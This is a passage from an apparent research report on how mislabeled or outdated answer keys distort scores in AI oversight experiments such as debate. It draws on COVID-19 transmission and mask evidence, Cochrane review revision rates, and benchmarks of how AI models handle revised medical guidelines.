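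One correction by Zhai and colleagues shows how hard it can be to call a label wrong. In the technique concerned, one AI model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is always, as the theory requires. Zhai and colleagues class the original answer as incorrect, though an engineer who measured the rate on real hardware might well defend it.

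They then tested eight AI models on the old and new versions of the text-only questions. For the seven in their table of results, scores rose by about 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The overall ranking stayed the same, but the lead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9. If the errors had been unrelated to the models' answers, correcting them should have widened the gaps between models. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

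The gap narrowed because Gemini had matched the original key more often on the faulty questions, 19.0% of the time compared with 14.4% for GPT-5.2. Some of those matches may have been legitimate, since a question with a notation error can still have the right answer. But the result fits the equation for shared errors, in which part of one model's lead comes from questions that did not measure what they were meant to. The new key may also be biased, because the team used AI models' answers to help find faults and so was less likely to notice a wrong label that most models agreed with.

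In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. A refined set should have fewer wrong labels, but anyone using it to score an oversight protocol would still need to check a sample to estimate e.

### Reporting a range

Based on these audits, 5%, 10% and 20% are reasonable error rates to try, although an exam built to defeat AI models probably has more wrong labels than a set of claims taken from news reports. The table shows the true gain that would produce the measured gain of 6.9 points.

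| How judges respond to mislabeled claims | e = 5% | e = 10% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 20 points away from the wrong label | 8.9 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| Errors unrelated to verdicts | 7.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| No net movement | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Move 6.9 points toward it, as on other claims | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Move 20 points toward it | 4.9 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Move 34.5 points toward it | 3.5 | 0 | −6.9 |

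A researcher who cannot narrow this down can at least report the break-even shift, which is the measured gain divided by twice the error rate e. For the COVID-19 debates it is 69 points if 5% of labels are wrong, 34.5 points if 10% are, and about 17 points if 20% are. Readers can then decide whether a shift of that size is believable. The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues measured is much less fragile, with a break-even shift of more than 80 points if 10% of labels are wrong.

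The 6.9-point gain is also subject to sampling error. If all the COVID-19 judges changed their answers about as often as the mainstream judges did, the margin of error is roughly 4.5 points either way, even if every label is correct. A larger experiment would narrow that margin but would not reduce the error from wrong labels, because the additional judges would be scored against the same labels.

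### Correcting the estimate from a re-checked sample

Experimenters can replace these guesses with evidence by re-checking the labels on claims drawn at random from the full key. They ask better-informed experts, who see neither the original labels nor the judges' verdicts, to work out the correct answers. They then rescore the sessions on those claims and add the resulting change in the gain to the gain measured in the whole experiment, which gives a corrected estimate. Correctly labeled claims contribute nothing to the change, and each mislabeled claim contributes minus twice the judges' shift toward its label, so the procedure estimates the 2ed in the equation directly.

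Suppose that experts re-checked 40 of the 121 COVID-19 claims, covering about 150 debate sessions, and found four wrong labels. Fifteen of the sessions concerned those four claims. The judge switched to the wrong label in four of these sessions and away from it in one. Under the old key, these five changes counted as a net improvement of three verdicts, but they were a net loss of three. Correcting the labels therefore lowers the measured gain by six verdicts in 150, or 4 points, to 2.9 points.

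Because so few sessions involved mislabeled claims, the correction has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, even if the sessions are treated as independent. The result is compatible with a true gain of 8 points or a small loss. For a key of 121 claims, re-checking every label makes more sense than sampling. Sampling becomes worthwhile when a key has thousands of labels and only a few hundred can be checked carefully.

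The sample of labels to re-check has to be random. If experimenters re-check only the labels that judges rejected after debate, because those look suspicious, every label they overturn will raise the score for debate. They will miss the wrong labels that debate persuaded judges to accept, which make the protocol look better than it is.

A re-check also finds only the errors that its reviewers are able to catch. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before it entered the set. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected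 version, released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

The reviews may have applied different standards for what counts as an error, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 42%. The second reviewers probably missed many of the same mistakes as the first. An experimenter who relied on their figure would have set e at 0.05 and reported a range that was far too narrow. These were mathematics problems, for which a checker with enough time can work through a proof, but experts re-checking a claim about masks or antiviral drugs can only consult the studies that exist at the time.

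## COVID-19 transmission and masks: how the right answer changed with the date

In April 2020, the World Health Organization's (WHO) position was that COVID-19 was not airborne. By the end of 2021, its website described airborne spread as one of the ways people catch it. Official advice on whether the public should wear masks reversed within weeks. An answer key records one of these positions as correct, so it matters why each of them changed. New evidence can show that an earlier label was wrong, but positions can also change because of a new definition, a different standard of proof or a better supply of masks, none of which can show this.

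### From "not airborne" to "airborne"

On 28 March 2020, WHO published *FACT CHECK* (2020), a graphic headlined "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". WHO said the virus spreads mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which are too heavy to hang in the air.

WHO was more guarded in a brief for health professionals dated the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). The brief defines airborne transmission as the spread of microbes in particles smaller than 5 micrometres, which can stay in the air for long periods and reach people more than a metre away. WHO thought this might be possible during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. It saw little sign of airborne transmission otherwise, and an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported none. A laboratory team had found the virus in aerosols (fine particles suspended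 in air) for up to three hours, but WHO objected that a high-powered machine had produced them in a way that did not resemble a human cough. WHO also noted that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart already recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients.

An annotator working that weekend could therefore have taken "false" from the graphic, "true during some hospital procedures" from the brief, or "experts disagree" from the brief's remark about the other agencies.

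In July, 239 scientists published an open letter asking WHO to reconsider. WHO's Benedetta Allegranzi replied at a press conference that the emerging evidence was "not definitive", but that airborne spread in crowded, closed and poorly ventilated places could not be ruled out (WHYY, 2020). WHO replaced the March brief two days later. WHO first acknowledged that aerosols can stay suspended or travel further than a metre on 30 April 2021, according to the timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads*. It added the word "airborne" on 23 December 2021, in what *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis, 2022) describes as a quiet edit to a web page.

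### New evidence, new definitions and new standards of proof

Part of the change was in the meaning of "airborne". WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) uses "airborne transmission" for any infection that begins when someone inhales infectious particles of any size, at short or long range. It uses a separate term, "direct deposition", for particles that land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. The text under the headline of the March 2020 graphic warned that people within a metre of a patient could be infected by breathing in the virus, which is airborne transmission under the 2024 definition. That definition would make the headline's denial of airborne transmission false even without new experiments.

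WHO agreed these terms with four public health agencies, including CDC, after a consultation that began in November 2021. Some points remained unsettled, and WHO postponed changes to its infection-control guidance until further research was done. Public Health Ontario (2021) had already judged the division between droplet and airborne spread useful for planning precautions but too simple to describe how the virus travels. It concluded that infection happens most easily at short range, through particles of many sizes.

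The March 2020 headline was already false when it was published. In 2021 WHO accepted that the virus can drift beyond a metre in a badly ventilated room, but the virus could already do this in 2020. Later variants were more contagious, but that was not the reason for the new wording. In this case, new evidence showed that the label was false. A more modest claim, that the virus spreads mainly between people who are close together, would have kept the label "true" throughout.

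WHO's standard of proof also changed. In March 2020, it had only weak evidence both for and against airborne spread, but it stated firmly that the virus was not airborne, when it would have been accurate to say that airborne spread had not been shown. By July, WHO was treating airborne spread as a possibility it could not rule out. It was responding to new reports, but it was also handling incomplete evidence differently.

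In March 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* concluded that Britain's early infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed spread by contact and failed to consider airborne spread properly. The inquiry recommends that future guidance treat every plausible route of transmission as possible until there is sufficient evidence against it. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to rule a route out. Under this rule, an official in March 2020 could have ordered airborne precautions on the evidence WHO had. An annotator applying the same rule to a true-or-false question about airborne spread would have needed a third label, "possible".

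Experts still disagree about how avoidable the error was. Greenhalgh and colleagues argue in *How Covid-19 spreads* that inaccurate accounts of transmission took hold early and led to a flawed policy with tragic consequences. But Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, had earlier refused to issue an interim recommendation on the subject. Her ruling explained that expert witnesses were not unanimous about transmission and agreed even less about high-grade masks.

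### Advice about masks and claims about masks

Until April 2020, American health officials advised people not to wear masks routinely unless they had symptoms or were caring for someone ill. On 3 April, CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* reversed this and recommended cloth coverings in places where keeping a distance is difficult, such as grocery stores.

CDC attributed the change to new evidence and listed seven recent studies. Judging by their titles, all seven concern infections without symptoms, undetected infections or the amount of virus that patients carry, and none is a test of masks. The studies mattered because people who feel well cannot know they should stay at home or cover their mouths. If many of them are infectious, asking everyone to wear a mask makes sense even if masks work no better than officials had thought.

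Supply also affected the advice. CDC recommended cloth masks because health workers needed the surgical masks and N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter fine particles). The recommendation was not evidence that cloth masks worked better than surgical ones.

WHO followed on 5 June 2020 with *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, which urged governments to encourage mask wearing in specific settings, such as shops and public transport, in areas where the virus was circulating. WHO acknowledged that widespread masking of healthy people was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". It based the new advice on other grounds, including studies of spread before symptoms, observational evidence from countries where the public wore masks, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance.

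WHO knew of no study on whether hospital staff wearing medical masks throughout a shift prevented COVID-19. Most of its expert group still supported the practice in areas where the virus was spreading, because they placed a high value on protecting health workers.

A recommendation about masks combines factual claims with judgements about cost, supply and acceptable risk. It can therefore be reasonable when the evidence is thin, and officials can withdraw it without any of the factual claims turning out to be false. An annotator who labeled "masks reduce infection" from official advice would have written "false" in March 2020 and "true" in June, although WHO had little direct evidence on either date. The claim that WHO advised governments on 5 June 2020 to encourage masks in certain settings is easy to label because it will always be true.

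WHO also distinguished between protecting other people and protecting the wearer, both of which "reduce infection" could mean. It recommended fabric masks only for source control, meaning that they might stop an infected wearer from passing on the virus, and not for protecting the wearer. It recommended medical masks to protect people aged 60 or over and those with certain illnesses when they could not keep a distance from others.

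### What laboratory tests and trials measured

Laboratory tests show clear differences between mask materials. WHO cited measurements in which cloth blocked from 0.7% to 60% of particles. A new medical mask must stop at least 95% of test droplets about 3 micrometres across. An N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of particles about 0.075 micrometres across, which are much harder to filter. It must also seal against the face, while air leaks around the edges of a medical mask.

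Such tests can settle the COVID-19 debate experiment's claim about cloth and surgical masks if someone specifies the fabric and the particle size. They cannot show how many infections a mask prevents, because that also depends on how well it fits, how often people wear it, and whether they catch the virus at home after taking it off.

Henning Bundgaard and colleagues ran the first large randomised trial of masks against COVID-19, in Denmark in April and May 2020. They enrolled 6,024 adults who spent more than three hours a day outside the home and assigned them to two groups. The mask group received surgical masks and advice to wear them when out, and the control group received neither. Among the 4,862 people who completed the trial, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the control group had been infected after a month. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections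 to a 23% increase.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and it gave no sign of an effect that large. It was too small to show whether masks had a smaller effect. Only 46% of the mask group reported wearing masks fully as recommended. Few other people in Denmark wore masks at the time, so the trial tested only whether masks protect the wearer, not what happens when infected people wear them too.

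In a trial of 600 Bangladeshi villages with about 342,000 adults, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out and promoted free masks in half the villages between November 2020 and April 2021. Proper mask wearing rose to 42% in those villages, compared with 13% in the others. COVID-like symptoms followed by a positive antibody test were about 9% less common in the mask villages (0.68% of adults compared with 0.76%), with a margin of error from an 18% reduction to no effect. Villages that received surgical masks had an 11% reduction. The estimate for cloth masks was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish a similar benefit from none.

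Because the campaign changed the behavior of fewer than a third of people, the 9% reduction may understate the effect of masks. If the benefit rose in proportion to mask wearing, which the trial did not test, going from no one wearing masks to everyone wearing them would prevent roughly 30% of such infections.

Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht questioned whether the 9% was real. The two groups had 1,086 and 1,106 confirmed cases, a difference of only 20. The rates differed mainly because the staff, who knew which villages were receiving masks, had enrolled more people there. If the extra people were less likely to fall ill or report symptoms, the mask villages would show a lower rate even if the masks did nothing. This objection makes a result on the edge of statistical significance harder to rely on, but it does not show that masks failed.

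### The Cochrane review and the dispute about it

Tom Jefferson and colleagues included both trials in their January 2023 update of a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covered 12 trials comparing medical or surgical masks with no masks. Most were from before the pandemic and studied influenza and similar illnesses.

Illness resembling influenza or COVID-19 was 5% less common in the groups assigned to masks (range 16% less to 9% more). Laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19 was 1% more common (range 28% less to 42% more). The reviewers wrote in the abstract that masks in the community "probably" make little or no difference to either outcome, and rated the evidence as moderate certainty. They warned that weaknesses in the trials and poor adherence made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

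Jefferson was blunter in an interview: "There is just no evidence that they make any difference. Full stop." Commentators cited the review as proof that masks do not work. In March 2023, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

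Those who read the trials as evidence against mask policies have a reasonable argument. People who choose to wear masks are often careful in other ways, and only randomisation reliably separates the effect of the mask from that of the caution. Poor adherence is also part of what happens when a government recommends masks. Officials should not promise a large benefit if a dozen trials of giving people masks find no clear benefit on average.

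The opposing argument is that a trial reveals little about the effect of wearing a mask if many participants don't wear theirs. Most of the trials took place when few people outside the study wore masks, and in some, researchers asked participants to wear them only at home with a sick relative. Averaging them with the Bangladesh trial mixes different viruses, settings and instructions.

Both sides can be right, because one is asking about mask promotion and the other about mask wearing. On the narrower question of what the review found, Soares-Weiser has the better case. A range from 28% fewer confirmed infections to 42% more does not justify concluding "little or no difference", let alone Jefferson's "full stop".

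A Norwegian trial that Runar Solberg and colleagues published in July 2024 shows how much the choice of outcome matters. They asked about half of 4,647 adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. Of those asked to wear masks, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. There was no clear difference in COVID-19 infections, which were too few for a precise estimate. Because participants knew whether they were wearing masks, their expectations may explain some of the difference in reported symptoms.

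### Respirators in hospitals

In Britain, accepting that the virus is airborne did not settle whether hospital staff needed respirators instead of surgical masks, even though respirators filter small particles far better. Minutes that BBC News reported in *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* indicate that officials disagreed in December 2020 about moving to FFP3 masks, the highest European grade of respirator. One of them, Colin Brown, argued that the understanding of aerosol transmission had changed and raised the move as a precaution.

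*'Almost superhuman' staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that the COVID-19 inquiry found no conclusive evidence for adopting FFP3 masks. The British Medical Association was disappointed and pointed to studies in which these masks gave much better protection than surgical ones. The COVID-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance, which represents health workers and scientists, welcomed the inquiry's acceptance of airborne spread, but BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn* records its view that the report is of little practical use.

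The main randomised comparison during the pandemic, by Mark Loeb and colleagues in 2022, involved 1,009 health workers in four countries. COVID-19 infected 10.5% of those assigned medical masks and 9.3% of those assigned N95 respirators. The results ruled out a doubling of risk with medical masks, but not a 50% increase. Both "no conclusive evidence" and "respirators may well be better" are fair descriptions of that result.

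### One judge scored at four dates

Suppose a judge marks two claims, "COVID-19 spreads through the air" and "masks reduce infection", as false before a debate and true afterwards. The experimenters have four answer keys. An annotator wrote each key using one prominent document per claim, much as *Check-COVID* used one abstract per claim.

| Date of key | Spreads through the air | Masks reduce infection | Score before debate | Score after debate |
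|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2020 | False (WHO graphic) | False (US advice against routine masking) | 100% | 0% |
| 1 July 2020 | False (WHO's June account of droplets and contact) | True (WHO's June advice) | 50% | 50% |
| 31 December 2021 | True (WHO's edited web page) | True (Bangladesh trial) | 0% | 100% |
| 1 May 2024 | True (WHO terminology report) | False (abstract of the Cochrane review) | 50% | 50% |

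The judge's verdicts are the same in every row, but debate appears to lower accuracy by 100 points in the first row, raise it by 100 points in the third, and leave it unchanged in the second and fourth. The example is extreme because it has only two claims. The COVID-19 debate experiment had 121. If judges saw each claim equally often and all of them switched in this way on these two, reversing both labels would still move the measured gain by 3.3 points, almost half of the 6.9 points the researchers found.

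The labels in the airborne column changed once, and the later ones are correct. If the experimenters kept the judge's verdicts, they could rescore them with the 2024 answer key and find that debate had led the judge to the right conclusion.

Using the latest answer key does not help with masks. The mask label changed twice, but neither change showed that the previous label was false, because the annotators had answered different questions. The first two reported what officials advised, the third reported whether a campaign in Bangladeshi villages reduced symptomatic infections, and the fourth reported the average result in trials of several viruses. An annotator who read Soares-Weiser's statement instead of the abstract would have marked the claim as open in May 2024. Experimenters would then score the judge only on airborne spread, and the effect of debate in the last row would rise from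 zero to 100 points.

### Mask claims specific enough to label

The claim "Masks reduce infection" doesn't specify the type of mask, who wears it, where and how consistently they wear it, or which infections count. Some versions that include these details can be given a ground-truth label, while others are still open questions.

| Rewritten claim | Label | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| New medical masks that meet the usual standards stop at least 95% of test droplets | True | The standards require it |
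| In Denmark in spring 2020, giving adults surgical masks and advising them to wear them outside the home halved their infections within a month | False, narrowly | The largest reduction compatible with the trial is 46% |
| The same Danish measure reduced infections by some amount | Open | The trial is compatible with a benefit, no effect or some harm |
| In the Bangladesh trial, symptomatic infections confirmed by antibody test were less common among adults enrolled in villages that received masks | True | The published rates are 0.68% and 0.76% |
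| The masks caused that difference | Disputed | The result is borderline, and critics attribute it to enrolment |
| For hospital staff giving routine care, N95 respirators prevent more COVID-19 infections than medical masks | Open | The randomised comparison was too imprecise |
| If everyone in a crowded, poorly ventilated room wears a well-fitting N95 respirator throughout, fewer people catch COVID-19 than if no one wears a mask | Probably true | Filtration tests and airborne spread support it, but no trial has tested it directly |

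The versions with firm labels concern a manufacturing standard or the results of a particular trial. A judge can get these right by finding the relevant document, and debaters can quote it, so these versions resemble the reading tests on which debate already performs well. The claims about respirators are closer to what a hospital manager would ask an AI system. A careful judge should be fairly confident, but not certain, about the one involving a crowded room.

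## How often medical conclusions are revised, and what AI models remember of them

Cochrane reviews are a better guide than the COVID-19 pandemic to how fast a typical answer key goes out of date, because reviewers sometimes return to a question years later and write a new conclusion. Official positions on COVID-19 changed within months because the disease was new, whereas most medical questions are older.

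*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduces MedRevQA, a dataset built from the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini rewrote each review's objective as a question and labeled its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For example, a 2011 review of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children called for larger trials, so it was labeled "not enough information". The 2019 review of the same question found that antibiotics may help, though perhaps only a little, and was labeled "supported".

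### One in three or one in 27

Cochrane reviewers had examined 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed on 512 of them, or 33%. Vladika and colleagues collected these 512 in a second dataset, MedChangeQA. Another 12,122 questions had only one review. If they are included, the verdict changed on about 4% of 13,657 questions.

Neither percentage measures the chance that a medical conclusion will change. The lower one counts a question as unchanged if nobody revisited it, even if the first review appeared in 2023. The higher one applies to all questions only if the unrevisited ones would have changed just as often.

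Reviewers don't choose at random which questions to revisit. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that 64.3% of 8,477 reviews had never been updated. Public records do not show why. There may have been no new trials, or reviewers may not have had time to read them.

The bias could run in either direction. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, point out that reviewers may hurry to update when they hear of a trial that contradicts their review, which would make updated reviews look less stable than the rest. But a heavy workload may lead them to put off those updates. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, found some sign of delay. Reviews whose conclusions changed took a median of 48 months to update, versus 33 months for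 the others, although only eight reviews had changed conclusions.

Those eight were 4% of the 204 updates that Bashir and colleagues examined. French and colleagues found changed conclusions in 23 of 254 updated reviews (9%) over four years. *The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (Bastian, Doust and colleagues) found major changes in 2.8% of 177 reviews updated in 2003. All three are far below the 33% in MedRevQA, partly because MedRevQA covers up to 24 years and several updates per question.

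The labeling method also affects the results. French and colleagues had two people compare the old and new conclusions and look for a change in meaning. In MedRevQA, an AI model labeled each abstract separately, so a slightly less hedged conclusion could move a question into another category. Two annotators judged 92% of a sample of 100 labels correct, and they checked and corrected all the labels in MedChangeQA. *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) describes an earlier dataset, built in a similar way, in which 74% of reviews are labeled "not enough information", compared with 42% in MedRevQA. The earlier dataset covers only 2018 to 2023, but some of the difference probably comes from how readily each labeling model treated a hedged conclusion as a verdict.

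### Most changes were not reversals

Of the 512 questions whose label changed, the older label was "supported" for 152, "refuted" for 123 and "not enough information" for 237. The latest label was "supported" for 221, "refuted" for 131 and "not enough information" for 160. Because every label changed, these totals are enough to work out three kinds of change.

| Change of verdict | Questions | Share of the 512 |
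|---|---|---|
| From "not enough information" to supported or refuted | 237 | 46% |
| From supported or refuted to "not enough information" | 160 | 31% |
| Between supported and refuted | 115 | 22% |

Only the 115 questions in the bottom row are reversals. They make up 7.5% of the questions with repeated reviews and 0.8% of all questions.

Many oversight experiments use only true and false claims. Experimenters using this approach would have left out the 237 questions in the top row until there was a verdict. They would have included the 160 in the middle row in the answer key, with labels that later proved more certain than the evidence justified, though not necessarily false. Rebuilding the key every few years would therefore add or remove questions more often than it would switch answers from true to false.

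### Trials that overturn medical practice

Reversals look much more common in studies of what doctors do. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched three leading medical journals for trials in which an established practice turned out to be no better than an older or lesser one. They found 396 such reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so they could not produce a reversal. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24% were reversals.

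*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of one journal, found an even higher rate of reversal. Of 363 articles that tested standard care, 40.2% reversed it and 38% reaffirmed it, according to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*.

Researchers are more likely to run an expensive trial of a practice they have reason to doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results, so these findings don't show that between a quarter and two fifths of medical practice is wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that systematic reviews confirmed 53% of their 396 reversals, were inconclusive on 28%, and did not exist for the rest.

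In one of their cases, the same event is a reversal under one kind of label but not under another. An international advisory group on vitamin A supported giving supplements to infants under six months old, while WHO considered the evidence insufficient. A trial of about 23,000 newborns in Ghana then found no reduction in deaths. That result would switch a consensus label based on the advisory group's position from "true" to "false", but would move an evidence-relative label from "not enough information" to "refuted".

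Recommendations with more evidence behind them tend to last longer. Mark Neuman and colleagues followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American cardiology guidelines into the next edition. Of these, 495 were retained, 57 were downgraded or reversed, and 67 were omitted, according to Internal Medicine World Report. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) reports that the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted were about three times as high for recommendations based on expert opinion as for those based on several trials.

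### From a yearly rate to a label error rate

An experimenter can use such studies to estimate how many labels in an old answer key are out of date. If a share F of conclusions changes over T years at a steady pace, the yearly revision rate r is

r = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/T)

For French and colleagues' updated reviews, F is 9% and T is four years, so r is about 2.3%. If a fraction e₀ of the labels were wrong at the start, and every later revision exposes a wrong label, the expected label error rate after t years is

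e = e₀ + (1 − e₀) × [1 − (1 − r)^t]

At this rate, an answer key that began with 5% of its labels wrong would have about 15% wrong after five years. That increase would lower the break-even shift in the COVID-19 debate experiment from 69 points to about 22.

Which rate to use depends on what counts as a change. The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* cites John Hall and Cameron Platell's estimate that 0.75% of conclusions in surgical papers stop being true each year. In MedRevQA, questions with repeated reviews averaged 1.85 updates each, and Li and colleagues found a median of 57 months between updates. Together, these figures suggest that the 33% changed over roughly nine years, or 4.4% a year.

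At the other extreme, Shojania and colleagues looked for any new evidence important enough to justify updating a review. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) reports that such evidence had appeared for half of 100 reviews within 5.5 years, which implies 11.8% a year. The table shows the share of labels affected at each rate, assuming every label was correct at the start.

| What counts as a change | Yearly rate | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
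|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical conclusion no longer true (Hall and Platell) | 0.75% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Switch between supported and refuted (MedRevQA) | 0.9% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Major change in a review's conclusion (French and colleagues) | 2.3% | 5% | 11% | 21% |
| Any change of verdict (MedRevQA) | 4.4% | 9% | 20% | 36% |
| New evidence that justifies an update (Shojania and colleagues) | 11.8% | 22% | 47% | 72% |

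The rate in the bottom row is too high to use as a label error rate. If a drug's estimated benefit fell by half, that would justify an update, but the claim that the drug works would still be true. The rates in the top two rows suit a true-or-false answer key on settled subjects, and the middle two are more cautious choices for contested subjects. None of the rates comes from a field moving as fast as COVID-19 research did in 2020.

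A steady rate of revision is also a simplification. Shojania and colleagues found that reviews on cardiovascular topics needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of others. If an answer key mixes claims that are more and less likely to be revised, the less stable ones will go out of date first, so errors will build up quickly and then more slowly. Experimenters could reduce this problem by estimating separate rates for claims based on several trials and claims based on opinion.

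Researchers should measure an answer key's age from the date of its evidence, not its publication. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median of eight months between a review's last literature search and its publication. In Shojania and colleagues' sample, 7% of reviews already needed updating when they were published.

A newly written answer key can already be out of date. For *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) wrote 142 questions on current Australian clinical rules and tested 28 AI models on them between July and October 2026. Epstein recorded the source, date and exact wording behind each answer, and an automated check confirmed that the wording was still there. However, the answer on acute rheumatic fever did not match the current guideline, and Epstein corrected it on 23 October, after testing all the models. Such a check can confirm that an old page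 still exists, but it may miss a newer guideline published elsewhere.

### Revisions that change part of an answer

The calculation above treats a label as either current or out of date, and some revisions fit this description. In 2024, a European urology guideline recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug's American approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn (*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, 2026).

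Most revisions are less drastic. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and collected 1,709 revisions of 12 kinds, a dataset they call ChronoEvo. Only 148 (9%) are removals or replacements, and 541 are additions. Most of the rest change one element of the advice, such as the dose, test, treatment threshold, patient group or strength of the recommendation.

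Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults with a condition and now recommends it only for those under 65. The claim "the guideline recommends this drug for adults with the condition" is partly right under the new edition. An annotator updating the answer key could defend labeling it true or false, and a judge who knows about the age limit could reasonably give either verdict.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI models could handle such changes when given the evidence. They gave each of 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant passage from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, then graded whether each response recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new guidance.

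| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it | Gap between recognising and incorporating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest tested | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |

A response that fully incorporates a revision must also recognise it, so some gap was almost inevitable. The size of the gap is more informative, but the gap includes both serious errors and harmless omissions. Two clinicians examined 300 responses and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision. They judged 61 of those clinically incorrect, so the other 83 were still acceptable medical advice.

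GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the revisions, so it could have repeated its own mistakes when grading. When a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was nearly the same, at 31.4 points. The clinicians found a larger gap in their sample, which deliberately included extra cases of some kinds of revision. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence made its answers slightly more accurate but left the gap unchanged.

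This kind of error would be easy to miss in a debate. A debater could cite the latest guideline, describe the change correctly and still recommend the old dose. A judge who checked only whether the citation was current would accept the argument.

### Outdated answers and forgotten history

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed. They gave the models no date or documents, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The models chose the superseded verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

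That is weaker evidence of outdated memory than it appears. A model choosing among the three labels at random would pick the superseded one 33% of the time. A model's general caution also affects the result. One that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the older labels and 31% of the latest ones, and would look badly out of date. One that always answered "supported" would match 30% of the older labels and 43% of the latest. Models do differ in how often they answer "supported". On the *MedREQAL* questions, GPT-4 did so about two thirds of the time, and Mixtral about a quarter.

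Vladika and colleagues have better evidence in the models' explanations, which often referred to reviews many years old. They also searched the training data of OLMo 2, which is public, and found that older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, which makes sense because other writers have had longer to cite them.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Their test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". The researchers first asked what was recommended in the year of the current guideline, then in the year of the older one, which made the outdated recommendation correct.

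GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidance and 37.7% on historical guidance. Across the models, accuracy on historical guidance was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on current guidance. If a model ignored the year and gave the same answer to both versions of each question, its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's scores add up to 117%, so it must have answered both versions correctly on at least 17% of the questions. However, it often seems to have given the current recommendation when asked for the old one.

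The two studies measured different things. MedChangeQA's questions had no date, and the older answer was often that nobody knew yet. TempoMed-Bench's questions named a year and gave both recommendations, so a model had to know which one applied that year. A model could do badly on both tests if it had learned several generations of medical advice but not when each applied.

Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. The better of two search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on historical guidance only to 51.9%, and the other slightly lowered its accuracy on current guidance.

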